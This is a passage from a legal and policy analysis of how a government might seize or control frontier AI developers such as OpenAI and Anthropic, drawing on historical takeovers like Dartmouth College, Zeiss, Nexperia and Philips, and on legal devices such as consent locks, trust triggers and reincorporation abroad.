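| What the government takes | What it would probably pay | What the mission body would have left |
|---|---|---|
| All the OpenAI Foundation's shares | About $190 billion, plus something for the warrant and perhaps for control | Money and a charitable purpose |
| OpenAI's models and data centers | Their market value, paid to OpenAI | Control of a company with cash instead of AI |
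| Anthropic's Class T share | Perhaps almost nothing | Its trustees and purpose, but no vote |
| All of Anthropic's Class A and Class N shares | About $1.75 trillion, paid to investors | The power to elect four of seven directors |

The Anthropic figure is the company's approximate value at the end of its first day of trading, which the Associated Press reported in "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" (November 2026). By this reasoning, the government could spend $1.75 trillion on Anthropic's ordinary shares and still not control its board, or it could get a board majority for next to nothing. Anthropic separated control from money so that investors could not buy control. This works well against buyers who need a willing seller, but it makes control very cheap for a government that can force a sale.

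Investors might object that the government had reduced the value of their stock by taking the Class T share. Their claim would be weak, because the government would not have taken their shares, and they never had the right to elect the four directors elected by the Class T holder. They could still sue directors who favored the government at the company's expense.

A government might also drive the price down before buying. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue after the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk in 2026. Courts generally try to ignore changes in value caused by the taking itself. That would be harder if the government had acted against the company months earlier for a supposedly different reason.

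### Using patents and copyrights without permission

The government can sometimes use a company's technology without taking its shares or buildings. Section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code covers patented inventions and copyrighted works that the government uses without a license. The owner can sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims but cannot get an injunction to stop the use. The law also protects contractors who use the invention or work for the government with its authorization or consent.

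If Harrow had patented a training method, the Pentagon could hire a competitor to use it on a military model. Harrow's directors could refuse to license the patent, but their refusal would only lead a court to set the price. The court would base it on a reasonable license fee, however strongly Harrow's trust objected to automated targeting.

Section 1498 does not cover trade secrets or make a company hand over anything secret. This limits its value for frontier AI, because companies protect their training methods and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) mostly by keeping them secret. It is also unclear whether copyright covers weights, since they are produced by a training process rather than a human author. The Supreme Court did recognize in 1984 that the Constitution can require compensation for taking a trade secret.

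The law would matter more once the government had a copy of the model on its own systems, where the developer could not shut it down. If Anthropic's license to the Pentagon expired and the Pentagon kept using the model, Anthropic could probably sue for money under its contract or, if copyright applies, under section 1498. It would have much more trouble getting a court to order the Pentagon to stop, and without such an order a usage restriction would affect only how much the government had to pay.

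### Staff who can leave

The state can take a developer's buildings, shares and existing models, but not the people who know how to build the next model. Writing as jhallard in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a former technical employee of a frontier developer argues that a takeover could therefore defeat its own purpose. A developer's lead depends heavily on the unwritten knowledge of a few researchers. Many of them are already rich, and in California they can usually join a competitor whenever they like.

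The essay describes a hypothetical conflict between Anthropic and the government. After the government compels Anthropic to remove a model's refusals, employees work fewer late nights, and the project takes twice as long as normal. Three or four senior people leave within a month, starting with alignment researchers. Investors become nervous, and the company can no longer pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government guarantees the bills in return for board seats. By the time the government controls Anthropic, the best models come from elsewhere.

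This is a thought experiment, and its author chose each step, but there is some evidence for its main assumption. Senior staff left OpenAI over disagreements about safety and founded Anthropic, and the threat of mass resignations brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI in 2023. The essay adds that Meta hired leading researchers on pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still did not regain a place among the top American developers.

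Seizing the company could give the government some new power over its workers. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld contempt fines against the mine workers' union and its leader over a strike at mines the government had seized. A court might forbid an organized walkout at a seized AI company. It could not normally force an individual engineer to stay, and the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude would make any attempt very difficult. The government would have more influence over foreign staff because it controls their visas, but foreign staff are the hardest to clear for classified work.

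Staff departures would matter less if the government mainly wanted to use an existing model. If that model had been trained to refuse some requests, a few competent engineers with the weights might be able to remove the refusals, as researchers have done with openly available models using fairly little additional training. Building a successor is a much larger task. The essay estimates that a model obtained by compulsion would fall behind the leading commercial models within about three months.

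The strongest counterargument, from jhallard's own essay, is that AI companies are trying to automate their research, which would make them easier to coerce. AI agents already do a growing share of this research. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce because they might resign, but one with 15 executives supervising automated research would resemble an ordinary defense contractor. A government could wait until it needed fewer of these researchers. Nobody knows how soon that will be, and a government that feared a rival's progress might not want to wait.

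A government has a practical reason to keep a company's mission body in place for as long as it needs the company's staff. The officials who seized the coal mines and steel mills asked the existing managers to stay because they needed the output. An agency that took over Anthropic might similarly leave the LTBT and its directors in office to help retain researchers, some of whom joined because of the company's mission. The trust could use the agency's need for staff to bargain for a say in how the agency used the models, even if it had no legal right to one.

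## What happened to earlier mission-bound institutions under new control

No government has yet taken over a company with a mission body like OpenAI's or Anthropic's, so the closest evidence comes from other institutions. Governments have taken control of a college, a church's property, an industrial foundation and a peace institute, each with a founding document that people later tried to enforce in court. Two ordinary businesses cover situations that those cases don't. A Dutch court separated ownership of the chipmaker Nexperia's shares from the right to vote them, and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's kept an independent mission board after a private company bought it.

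### Dartmouth College and the Contracts Clause

In 1769 the royal governor of New Hampshire, acting for King George III, granted Dartmouth College a charter to educate Native American youth, along with English youth and others. Twelve trustees would run the college. They would choose their own successors, much as the members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) do now.

New Hampshire's legislature rewrote Dartmouth College's charter in 1816 without the trustees' consent. It renamed the college Dartmouth University, raised the number of trustees to 21 and let the governor and his council appoint the new ones. It also created a board of 25 overseers who could veto the trustees' main decisions. The old trustees refused to cooperate, and for about two years the college and the university operated separately in the same town. The university had the buildings, while the college taught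 most of the students in rented rooms.

The trustees sued William Woodward, the college's treasurer, who had sided with the state and kept the charter, the seal and the account books. New Hampshire's highest court ruled against the trustees in 1817 because it considered the college a public corporation. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the US Supreme Court reversed that decision five to one. The Constitution forbids states to pass any "Law impairing the Obligation of Contracts", and Chief Justice John Marshall treated the charter as a contract between the Crown, the trustees and the donors. He held that a public purpose did not make a private college the government's property.

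Dartmouth College survived New Hampshire's attempted takeover, and its trustees kept control. But the college largely failed in its commitment to educate Native Americans, graduating only about 20 in its first 200 years. New Hampshire was not to blame for this failure, which shows that trustees protected from a government can still neglect their institution's purpose.

The Contracts Clause would not protect OpenAI or Anthropic from Congress. It begins "No State shall", and the Supreme Court confirmed in the *Sinking-Fund Cases* (1879) that it does not cover the federal government. The Fifth Amendment still requires due process, and compensation for a taking, but it gives contracts much less protection. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a couple hurt in a train accident had settled their claim for free lifetime travel. Congress later banned free passes, and the Court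 held that the ban overrode the couple's contract because people who make contracts take the risk that Congress will use its power over interstate commerce. Investors and trustees who objected to a federal law canceling Anthropic's Class T share would probably get a similar ruling, although they could still claim compensation.

The Contract Clause has also become a weaker limit on the states. Justice Joseph Story noted in the Dartmouth case that a legislature granting a charter could reserve the right to change it. States soon began to do so, and Delaware's corporation law now reserves that right over every certificate of incorporation. Even without such a reservation, under *Sveen v. Melin* (2018) a state may interfere substantially with a contract if the law is a reasonable way to advance a significant and legitimate public purpose. If Delaware gave one of its officials a seat on the board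 of every frontier AI company, the Dartmouth decision would be an uncertain defense.

### The Latter-day Saints' corporation and cy pres

Mormon settlers set up a provisional government in what became Utah, and in 1851 it incorporated the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. The charter let the church hold unlimited property and make its own rules on worship and marriage. At the time, the church taught and practiced polygamy, which Congress banned in the territories in 1862.

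In 1887 Congress dissolved the Mormon church's corporation. It also told the attorney general to recover church land above a $50,000 limit, apart from places of worship and burial grounds, and to use the proceeds for Utah's schools. A court-appointed receiver took charge of the church's property, and the church had to rent some of its buildings from him.

The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three in *Late Corporation of the Church of Jesus Christ v. United States* (1890). Congress had ultimate authority over the territories, so it could repeal a charter that a territorial government had granted. This part of the decision does not transfer easily to AI companies incorporated in Delaware, because Delaware is a state and Congress would need another power, such as its power over interstate commerce, to dissolve a corporation there.

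The Court then had to decide what should happen to the property. Justice Joseph Bradley relied on cy pres, a doctrine whose name comes from the old legal French for "as near as possible". A court normally applies it in three steps:

1. It asks whether the donors gave the property to charity.
2. It asks whether their original purpose has become impossible, impractical or illegal.
3. If so, it redirects the property to a similar purpose that the donors would probably have accepted.

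Bradley concluded that the church had used its property partly to promote polygamy, so the government could direct the property to lawful charitable uses instead. Chief Justice Melville Fuller dissented. He argued that if the donors' purpose was as bad as the majority believed, a court could not reasonably look for another purpose as close to it as possible.

Four months after the decision, the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, advised members to stop entering plural marriages. Congress then returned the church's remaining money and other movable property in 1893 and its land in 1896. The corporation no longer existed, but the church survived with its leadership and almost all of its teachings. It had given up plural marriage, the commitment that had provoked Congress.

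Cy pres would matter most to the OpenAI Foundation, because it is a charity and would probably receive a large payment if the government took its shares. A federal official could then ask a court to redirect the money to military AI, on the ground that national security benefits humanity. The Foundation could answer that its purpose has not failed, because a charity with about $190 billion can still fund safety research. If a court found that the purpose had failed, the breadth of "benefits all of humanity" would hurt the Foundation, because many other uses could pass as similar. The LTBT is not a charity, so a court might not apply cy pres to it at all.

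### The two Carl Zeiss foundations

The physicist Ernst Abbe created the Carl Zeiss Foundation in the German city of Jena in 1889 and gave it ownership of the Zeiss optical company. Its 1896 statute promised employees pensions, paid holidays and a share of the profits, and directed surplus money to science and the University of Jena. Abbe had the government department responsible for the university administer the foundation.

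American troops reached Jena in April 1945, but the Allies had assigned the area to the Soviet Union. Before leaving in June, the Americans moved more than 80 Zeiss managers and scientists to the west, where they started a new factory. Soviet forces dismantled most of the old one. In 1948 the authorities in the Soviet zone expropriated the company and put what remained into a state-owned enterprise. They let the foundation continue to exist, but without its businesses. In 1949 a West German state recognized the town of Heidenheim as the foundation's new legal seat.

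Both sides claimed to be the real Zeiss, and from the 1950s they fought over the name in many countries. West German courts sided with Heidenheim. An American court did the same in *Carl Zeiss Stiftung v. VEB Carl Zeiss Jena* (1968), because it would not let an East German expropriation transfer trademarks that existed in the United States. An appeals court largely upheld the ruling two years later.

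The English case, *Carl Zeiss Stiftung v. Rayner & Keeler Ltd (No 2)*, depended on who could instruct lawyers for the foundation. An East German district council had inherited the university department's role and authorized a lawsuit in the foundation's name. Britain did not recognize East Germany, so the Heidenheim side argued that the council's acts had no legal effect. The House of Lords rejected this argument in 1966 because it treated the council as acting under the authority of the Soviet Union, which Britain did recognize.

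The two sides settled in 1971 by dividing the world's markets between them. They reunited their businesses in 1991, after German reunification, and a single foundation still owns both Zeiss and the glassmaker Schott.

The foundation therefore survived, arguably in two forms. It lost control of everything in Jena but regained a business in the west, where it kept up Abbe's commitments to employees and research. The Heidenheim side could do this because it had experienced staff and trademarks that East Germany could not reach, and a government willing to recognize its claim.

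Abbe's case also shows the risk of giving a public office a role in a private mission. He chose a department he trusted, but its powers later passed to officials of a regime he could not have foreseen. California's attorney general holds similar powers over the OpenAI Foundation, and those powers will pass to every future holder of the office.

### The United States Institute of Peace

According to the D.C. Circuit's *United States Institute of Peace v. Kenneth Jackson* (2025), Congress created the institute in 1984 as "an independent, nonprofit, national institute" to promote peace abroad. The president appoints 12 of its 15 board members with the Senate's approval, and the founding statute limits his power to remove them. The other three seats go to the secretaries of state and defense and the president of the National Defense University.

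In February 2025 President Trump ordered the institute to shrink to the minimum the law required. On 14 March he dismissed the appointed board members without giving any of the reasons the statute allows. The three remaining members replaced the institute's president and transferred its headquarters to another federal agency. Congress probably intended those three seats to connect the institute with the government, but they also provided a working board as soon as the independent members were gone.

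Five of the dismissed members sued. The district court refused them an emergency order in March 2025 but gave final judgment in their favor in May. They have lost almost every ruling since:

| Date | Court | Ruling | Who had control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2025 | District court | The dismissals were illegal; the old board returns and many later decisions are void | The old board |
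| 27 June 2025 | D.C. Circuit, three judges | Suspended that judgment during the appeal | The administration |
| 24 July 2025 | D.C. Circuit, full court | Declined to reconsider the suspension | The administration |
| 26 November 2025 | D.C. Circuit | Declined to lift part of the suspension | The administration |
| 30 September 2026 | D.C. Circuit | Blocked the carving of Trump's name on the headquarters, but left the suspension in place | The administration |

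In the May ruling, Judge Beryl Howell called the takeover a "gross usurpation of power", as JURIST's *US federal judge rules Trump lacks authority* (2025) reported. Her opinion, excerpted in The Jackpot's *United States Institute of Peace v. Kenneth Jackson*, found that the institute was neither a traditional executive agency nor an entirely private nonprofit, but accepted that it was part of the government for separation-of-powers purposes. The D.C. Circuit agreed on that last point but thought the institute also exercised substantial executive power, so the president could probably dismiss its board at will. The judges cited its work on a ceasefire in the Philippines and on talks between Armenia and Azerbaijan.

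In July, the full D.C. Circuit left the suspension in place without giving reasons. Mealey's *Partial Vacatur Of Stay Pending Appeal In Peace Nonprofit Workers' Suit Denied* (2025) reported the November refusal. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) then hurt the dismissed members' chances by reversing a judgment in favor of Rebecca Slaughter, a Federal Trade Commission member whom Trump had dismissed. The decision affirmed the president's power to remove senior officers, except those on the Federal Reserve Board, according to Reason's *Does the President's Removal Power Extend to the Voice of America?* (2026).

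The institute has had one small success recently. Fayaz (2026) reported in *Another DC institution battles Trump over putting his name on building* that in September 2026 it asked the court to stop the administration from permanently carving Trump's name into its headquarters. The court agreed, but the administration still ran the institute, according to The Stochastic Parrot's comparison of press coverage, *The Court Blocked the Carving* (2026). The appeal was still pending at the time. The institute still exists, but its independent board has lost control and the new leadership has abandoned most of its work.

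The president could not dismiss the LTBT's trustees or the OpenAI Foundation's directors in the same way. The D.C. Circuit treats a corporation as part of the government only if the government created it by a special law, created it to further government objectives, and keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. OpenAI and Anthropic meet none of these conditions. An independent AI laboratory created by Congress, with a board appointed by the president, would probably meet all three. Its directors could be easier to remove than those of a private company, even if the law creating it strongly protected them.

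Another D.C. Circuit decision shows that requiring a separate body's consent to a dismissal can still protect an official inside government, even when that body no longer functions. On 10 November 2026 the court upheld an order against dismissing the head of the broadcaster Voice of America, because a statute requires an advisory board to approve the dismissal. Trump had removed six of that board's seven members in 2025, so it could not meet to approve anything. Reason notes that the president therefore has no practical way to replace the broadcaster's head, and expects the administration to take the case further. The Supreme Court may not let the ruling stand.

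### Nexperia's suspended owner

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. It had no public mission, and its founding documents gave Wingtech the ordinary rights of an owner, including the right to choose directors. The case matters because the Dutch authorities took those rights away without buying the company.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to give himself the power to block or reverse decisions at Nexperia, which was owned by Wingtech. A week later the Enterprise Chamber, a specialized company court in Amsterdam, suspended Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as Nexperia's chief executive. The court also gave a director it had appointed the deciding vote on the board and put all but one of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent custodian.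 Nexperia's senior managers had asked the court for these measures, and the government supported the request.

The minister suspended his order in November 2025 after talks with China, but the court's measures continued. A year later the court ordered Wingtech not to interfere with Nexperia. According to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, Wingtech must also withdraw some of its claims in Chinese courts or pay penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China. Its shares had lost more than 70% of their value during 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

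Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reported that the court-appointed officials plan to find out whether investors would buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. A temporary measure that left Wingtech's ownership intact could therefore lead to Wingtech permanently losing control of Nexperia.

But the officials never gained full control of Nexperia either. Most of its chips pass through a factory in China for packaging, and managers there stopped taking instructions from the Dutch headquarters in October 2025. Nexperia now wants $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others for allegedly building a rival supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech rejects the allegations and accuses the court-appointed managers of discriminating against Chinese investors (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations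 in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026). It is claiming 8 billion yuan, about $1.1 billion, from Nexperia and other defendants (China Daily, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026).

Nexperia still exists but is divided. Wingtech lost control of the Dutch part, and there was no mission to preserve. Delaware courts have no close equivalent of the Dutch procedure. They can appoint a custodian when directors or stockholders are deadlocked, but they do not normally transfer an owner's votes to someone else because of mismanagement. Congress could create such a power, and a court could then use it to transfer the vote of Anthropic's Class T share without anyone having to put a price on it.

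### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement preserved an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. The board's independent members chose their own successors and could override Unilever on matters within their responsibility. Unilever controlled the finances and daily operations.

The arrangement worked without much public conflict for two decades. In 2021 the independent board announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever objected. Seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension fund money from Unilever, according to Gioino. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls.

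Ben & Jerry's independent board sued Unilever in New York to block the deal. It also complained that Unilever had stopped paying its members. In August 2022 a judge refused to block the deal because the board had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, and the two sides settled that December. The board sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of silencing Ben & Jerry's public statements about Gaza.

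Unilever dismissed the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's in 2025, and the co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned later that year. Unilever then separated its ice cream business into a new company, Magnum. In December 2025 Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit that made the chair of Ben & Jerry's independent board ineligible to continue.

The board still exists, but it lost control over the decision it cared about most, and its new parent now has a say in who may serve on it. Harvard's Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argue, in a paper Gioino describes, that the board achieved the opposite of what it wanted, since the ice cream is now on sale permanently in the disputed territories. They are right about the Israeli decision, but their claim about the harm to Unilever is harder to assess. Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion in market value in the months after the announcement, though some of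 the fall followed its unpopular attempt to buy a health-products business in January 2022.

Unilever bypassed Ben & Jerry's board without abolishing it. It controlled the assets, so it transferred the Israeli business to someone the board could not instruct. A government that controlled an AI company's operations could do something similar by giving another contractor a copy of the model.

### What went with survival

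| Institution | Who ended up in control | What the new controller could not reach | Help from a court | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth College | The original trustees | Teachers and most students | Yes, after more than two years | Fees and gifts |
| Latter-day Saints' church | Its own leaders, without most of its property until the 1890s | Members and their loyalty | No | Substantial, but the receiver took it |
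| Zeiss foundation | East Germany in Jena, the foundation in the west | Senior staff and foreign trademarks | Yes, in West Germany and the United States | Earnings of the new western business |
| Institute of Peace | The administration | Very little | For 39 days | Mostly from Congress |
| Nexperia | Court-appointed officials, but local managers in China | The Chinese factory | Yes, against the owner | Its own revenue |
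| Ben & Jerry's | The parent company | Very little | No | Controlled by the parent |

Whether a court would act while there was still something to save mattered more than standing. In every case, the people who lost control could put their arguments to a court, so standing does not explain the differences. The dismissed members of the peace institute's board and the directors at Ben & Jerry's both had standing, and neither kept control. Dartmouth's trustees eventually won because they had kept the college going for more than two years without its buildings.

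Assets abroad were useful only with another government's help, and they tended to produce a second institution instead of preserving the first. The western Zeiss foundation did not get Jena back for more than 40 years, and Nexperia's Chinese factory became a rival to the company's headquarters.

Money helped an institution only if the new controller could not take the money. The Latter-day Saints had wealth that Congress could seize, and the threat of losing it permanently helped pressure the church to change its teaching. Dartmouth's fees and gifts were much smaller, but they came from people who could choose which institution to support.

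Which opponent an institution faced may have mattered most to the outcome. Of the six groups, only Dartmouth's trustees kept everything they had controlled before. They were resisting a state, which had to obey the Supreme Court's reading of the federal Constitution. The two institutions that faced the federal government both fared worse.

Six cases cannot support a general rule. They are all well-known, well-documented disputes, so institutions that gave in quietly would be missing. Even if the six were a random sample, one complete success in six would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 64%. The cases are better evidence of what can happen, such as a board keeping its seats while losing its purpose, than of how often it happens.

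AI companies also differ from all six institutions in ways that mostly favor the government. Dartmouth could teach in rented rooms, and about 80 people could restart Zeiss. A frontier developer that lost its data centers would need billions of dollars' worth of computing power from a few suppliers, all of which have their own reasons to please the government. Its researchers could leave, as the Zeiss staff did, but they would lack the computing power to train a new model.

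The time a lawsuit takes would be an even greater problem. Dartmouth was worth as much to its trustees in 1819 as in 1816, but an AI model can fall behind its competitors within months. The trustees could also keep the college's promise simply by teaching, while a promise about how others may use a model can be broken thousands of times before a court rules.

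## Legal designs meant to outlast a takeover

Courts can take years to restore a mission body's powers, so a company that fears a takeover would want protections that work before anyone sues. It could require its mission body's consent to major decisions, or arrange for powers to move or lapse when a government steps in. It could also move its legal home abroad, have a separate party hold its most valuable rights, write its promises into every deal, or train its principles into the model. No court has tested any of these protections at a frontier AI company, so most of the evidence comes from statutes and cases about other businesses.

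### Consent locks

A consent lock stops a company from taking a particular step unless a named body or an unusually large majority agrees. The OpenAI Foundation's written approval rights are an example. Delaware law makes these clauses hard to repeal. If a certificate of incorporation requires 80% of the votes for some decision, holders of 51% cannot delete the requirement.

A lock also has to cover indirect routes, because a government with enough votes could merge the company into a shell company whose certificate had no lock. In 1989 a Delaware judge held that Warner Communications' preferred stockholders, who could vote on certificate amendments that harmed them, had no such vote on a merger that harmed them. In 1998 the Delaware Supreme Court reached the opposite result for Avatex because its certificate added the words "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

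The most useful provision for an AI company would stop its board from giving a government a veto by contract. The certificate of incorporation could require the mission body's consent before the company gives any government a say over how it trains, releases or withdraws models. Delaware law does not let a contract with a stockholder override the certificate, so a veto signed without that consent would probably be unenforceable. The agency could hardly claim it didn't know about the requirement, because certificates are public.

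This would protect the mission body's control and the company's commitments against a control agreement, but only as long as the people holding the veto refused. Anthropic's trust had four members when the company listed its shares, and a government could put pressure on each of them. Requiring a second consent, perhaps from employees, would make it harder to force an agreement through, but it would also slow down sensible agreements, such as one to share warnings about a dangerous model.

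A lock does not stop a valid government order, because the order needs nobody's consent. In a taking, a lock might even help the government. If the government acquired the share that carried the veto, the lock meant to protect the mission body's veto would make it hard for the company to remove the government's.

### Triggers

A trigger changes who holds a power when a stated event occurs. Wealthy people use triggers in offshore trusts to keep money away from creditors. The best-known American test of this was a fraud case in a federal appeals court, *FTC v. Affordable Media, LLC* (Wiggins, 1999). Denyse and Michael Anderson had sold investments in a Ponzi scheme and kept their commissions in a Cook Islands trust.

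The Andersons were trustees alongside a local company, AsiaCiti. Under the trust agreement, a court order that threatened the trust's property counted as an "event of duress". Any trustee in that court's country then automatically lost office, and the property passed to a trustee in another country.

In April 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the Andersons, and a judge ordered them to bring the money back to the United States. They faxed the instruction to AsiaCiti in May. AsiaCiti replied that the order was an event of duress and, as the clause required, removed the couple as trustees and kept the money where it was. But the Andersons were still in the United States, where the judge jailed them for contempt in June and did not order their release until December.

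People who cannot obey a court order normally have a defense to contempt. The Andersons lost because they were also the trust's "protectors", with the power to certify that no event of duress had occurred. They tried to resign as protectors once the FTC pointed this out. They had also obtained more than $1 million from the trust to pay taxes. The appeals court doubted that people who deliberately make obedience impossible can ever use the defense, but it left the question open and said that their burden of proof would be "especially high".

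Accounts differ on how much the FTC eventually recovered. Alper Law's *FTC v. Affordable Media Case Analysis* puts the trustee's 2002 payment at $1.2 million, compared with a judgment of $26.6 million.

A mission trust would face the same choice between keeping control and giving it up. If its American trustees had the power to recover the trust's property, a judge could order them to use it. Without that power, the mission would depend on foreign trustees whom no one in the United States could correct. A judge might have more sympathy for trustees protecting a safety mission than for the Andersons, but could still jail the trustees for disobeying a valid order.

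A share in an American company is also much harder to hide than money. Delaware law treats shares in its corporations as located in Delaware, wherever the owner lives. If Harrow AI's trust transferred the share it uses to elect directors to a trustee in the Cook Islands, a Delaware court could tell Harrow who the rightful holder was. The transfer would also put a foreigner in control of an American AI company, which would give the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States grounds to intervene, as it did at U.S. Steel.

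A more modest trigger could work at home. Harrow's trust agreement could name successors who would take office immediately if officials pressed the current trustees to resign. It could also void any consent the trustees gave within 90 days of a formal federal threat, such as the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic in February 2026. The Andersons lost mainly because they had the power to decide what counted as duress, so the clause should depend on a public event rather than someone's opinion.

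With this clause, an agency could not get a quick signature by threatening the trustees. It would have to wait, or issue an order that a statute authorized and a court could review. But the clause would void only the trustees' consent. If the agency needed only the board's signature, the clause would make no difference unless Harrow's certificate also required the trust's approval.

Harrow could also make the share useless to a government by having it lose its votes if it passes to anyone not bound by the trust's purpose. Delaware allows this because a share's rights can depend on outside events. Anthropic instead keeps its directors' public benefit duties in force even if its Class T share passes to an outsider. If Harrow's share lost its votes, the founders' 50.1% would presumably decide who filled the trust's four seats, which would help only while the founders were willing and able to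 resist.

Congress could override any of these triggers in a conservatorship statute. The law for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac already lets a conservator enforce most contracts even if they are written to end when a conservatorship begins. A similar law for AI companies could also cover certificates and trust agreements.

### Philips in 1940

The Dutch electronics company Philips prepared for a takeover more thoroughly than almost any other business. *Anton Philips 1874-1951* (Metze, 2004) reports that the company's lawyers began planning after Germany annexed Austria in 1938. They wanted to keep an occupier from controlling the foreign subsidiaries and other countries from seizing them as enemy property.

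In May 1939 Philips set up a trust with Britain's Midland Bank for its businesses in Britain and the Commonwealth. The company's managers ran these businesses until a "specified event", such as a war that stopped them from managing freely. The trustees then took control on behalf of the shareholders, but shareholders in enemy or occupied territory could not exercise any rights. A second trust, in Connecticut, received almost $18 million in assets.

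That left the parent company, whose legal seat was in the Netherlands. Dutch law did not let companies move their seats, so Philips asked the government to change it, and one of the company's executives helped draft the bill. Queen Wilhelmina signed it on 26 April 1940, two weeks before Germany invaded.

Anton Philips, who had led the company for decades, left for England on a British destroyer on 13 May with most of the directors. Two days later he and two colleagues met in London and formally recorded the transfer of the company's seat to Curaçao, a Dutch colony in the Caribbean. The three men held seven of the ten priority shares, which controlled the company. One of the two colleagues had obtained the justice minister's agreement in principle while crossing the North Sea on another destroyer.

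The legal plan worked, but the plan to move the factories failed within a day. German parachutists captured a bridge on the route, and none of the machines in the convoys reached its destination. Anton's son Frits stayed behind, took charge of the factories in Eindhoven and told subsidiaries elsewhere in Europe that he was ready for their orders. His dispute with the directors, who had settled in New York, lasted more than a year. Meanwhile, Philips built radio equipment for the German army, although staff at its Eindhoven laboratory stalled some of the research the Germans demanded, according to Hagenbeuk (2023), in *Het Nat.Lab. rond WO II*. The headquarters returned to Eindhoven in January 1946.

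Philips survived as an entity, and its directors kept control of most of the business outside occupied Europe. They lost control of what they could not move, including the main factories and most of the researchers.

Their own government also helped them. On 24 May 1940 the Dutch government in exile took ownership of foreign assets belonging to people and companies in the Netherlands, to keep the assets from the Germans, but it exempted companies that had moved their seats with official approval. *Netherlands Royal Decree of May 24, 1940, and Power of Attorney* (1940), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York circular to American banks, includes a State Department letter formally acknowledging the decree. Many other Dutch companies moved their seats to Curaçao, according to the Nationaal Archief Curaçao. The Hong Kong Government Gazette's *Trading with the Enemy* (1941) shows that the British colonial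 government there published lists of the transfers that the Dutch had certified.

Philips had its own government's permission to flee an invader, and the governments whose recognition it needed were on its side. An American AI company escaping a federal takeover would be in the opposite position.

### Could an American AI company leave?

Delaware lets foreign companies prepare for an emergency move much like the one Philips used. Under section 389 of the Delaware Code's *Domestication of non-United States entities* subchapter, a company can file its papers in advance, and they stay confidential unless it moves. In an emergency, it can transfer its legal home to Delaware by sending one signed message to the secretary of state. Emergencies include war, domination by a foreign power, and the nationalization of a material part of the company's property, or an immediate threat of any of these.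 After the move, the company follows its home country's law as it stood just before the move, so Delaware would ignore a later nationalization decree that rewrote the company's rules.

Section 389 works in only one direction. Delaware adopted it without a matching way out for its own companies, as Business Law Today's *Conversion, Domestication, Transfer, and Continuation of Entities under the DGCL* notes. A later addition, section 390, does let a Delaware company move abroad, but more slowly:

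1. The board approves the move and names the new country.
2. The company gives every stockholder at least 20 days' notice of a meeting.
3. Holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares approve.
4. The company files a certificate with Delaware's secretary of state.

At Anthropic, the trust's four directors and the founders' 50.1% could supply the votes to move the company abroad. But a public notice would give the government nearly three weeks to intervene, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic only three days to answer its ultimatum. The OpenAI Foundation would also have to give Delaware's attorney general 10 days' notice and California's 21 if its headquarters leaves the state.

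A government that gained enough votes could also use section 390 to move the company to a country whose law did not recognize the mission body's powers. Under the Delaware Code, a restriction on mergers normally also restricts a move abroad if the company was incorporated before August 2023. A newer company would need to write that protection into its certificate.

Moving the legal seat abroad would change the law that governs the company's internal affairs, but the staff and data centers would stay where they are, and federal officials could still give orders to anyone in the United States. If they seized the company's American operations and installed new directors, a foreign court might refuse to recognize those directors. The company could then split in two, as Zeiss did, with the American half holding the data centers.

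A company that tried to move its models abroad would face export controls like those that led Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026. The United States also restricts exports of the advanced chips the company would need there. Becoming a foreign company could also increase the government's power over it, because after declaring an emergency the president can block dealings in foreign-owned property, a power from which domestic companies have more protection.

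Relocation could still preserve the mission in some form. Like Philips, an AI company could put its foreign subsidiaries and some of its money in a trust abroad before any threat appeared. If the federal government took the American business, the foreign trustees could fund safety research or start a small laboratory, but they would have no say over the frontier models in the United States.

### Divided ownership

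Unilever could get around the independent board at Ben & Jerry's because Unilever owned the business. An AI company could prevent this by giving its mission body ownership of something the company cannot operate without. Harrow's trust, for example, might own the model weights and any related patents and copyrights, and license them to Harrow for every purpose except automated targeting.

This would be a strong defense against a control agreement. Harrow could not sell the Pentagon a right it did not have, and its executives could truthfully say so. The Pentagon would need a second agreement with the trust. The trust could also sue Harrow for breaking the license, without having to show that Harrow's directors had failed to balance the public benefit with other interests.

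A compulsion order would get around most of this. If a valid order under the Defense Production Act required Harrow to supply the model for targeting, the Act would shield Harrow from the trust's claims for damages for breaking the license. The government could also use the trust's patents and copyrights without permission and pay later.

Separate ownership would change how much the government had to pay in a taking. Anthropic's trust might get almost nothing for its Class T share, but Harrow's trust would own rights that earned license fees, and the government would have to pay their market value. A court might still put a low value on the right to use the model for targeting, since the trust had never been willing to sell it. The trust would have enough money to continue its work but would lose control of the model.

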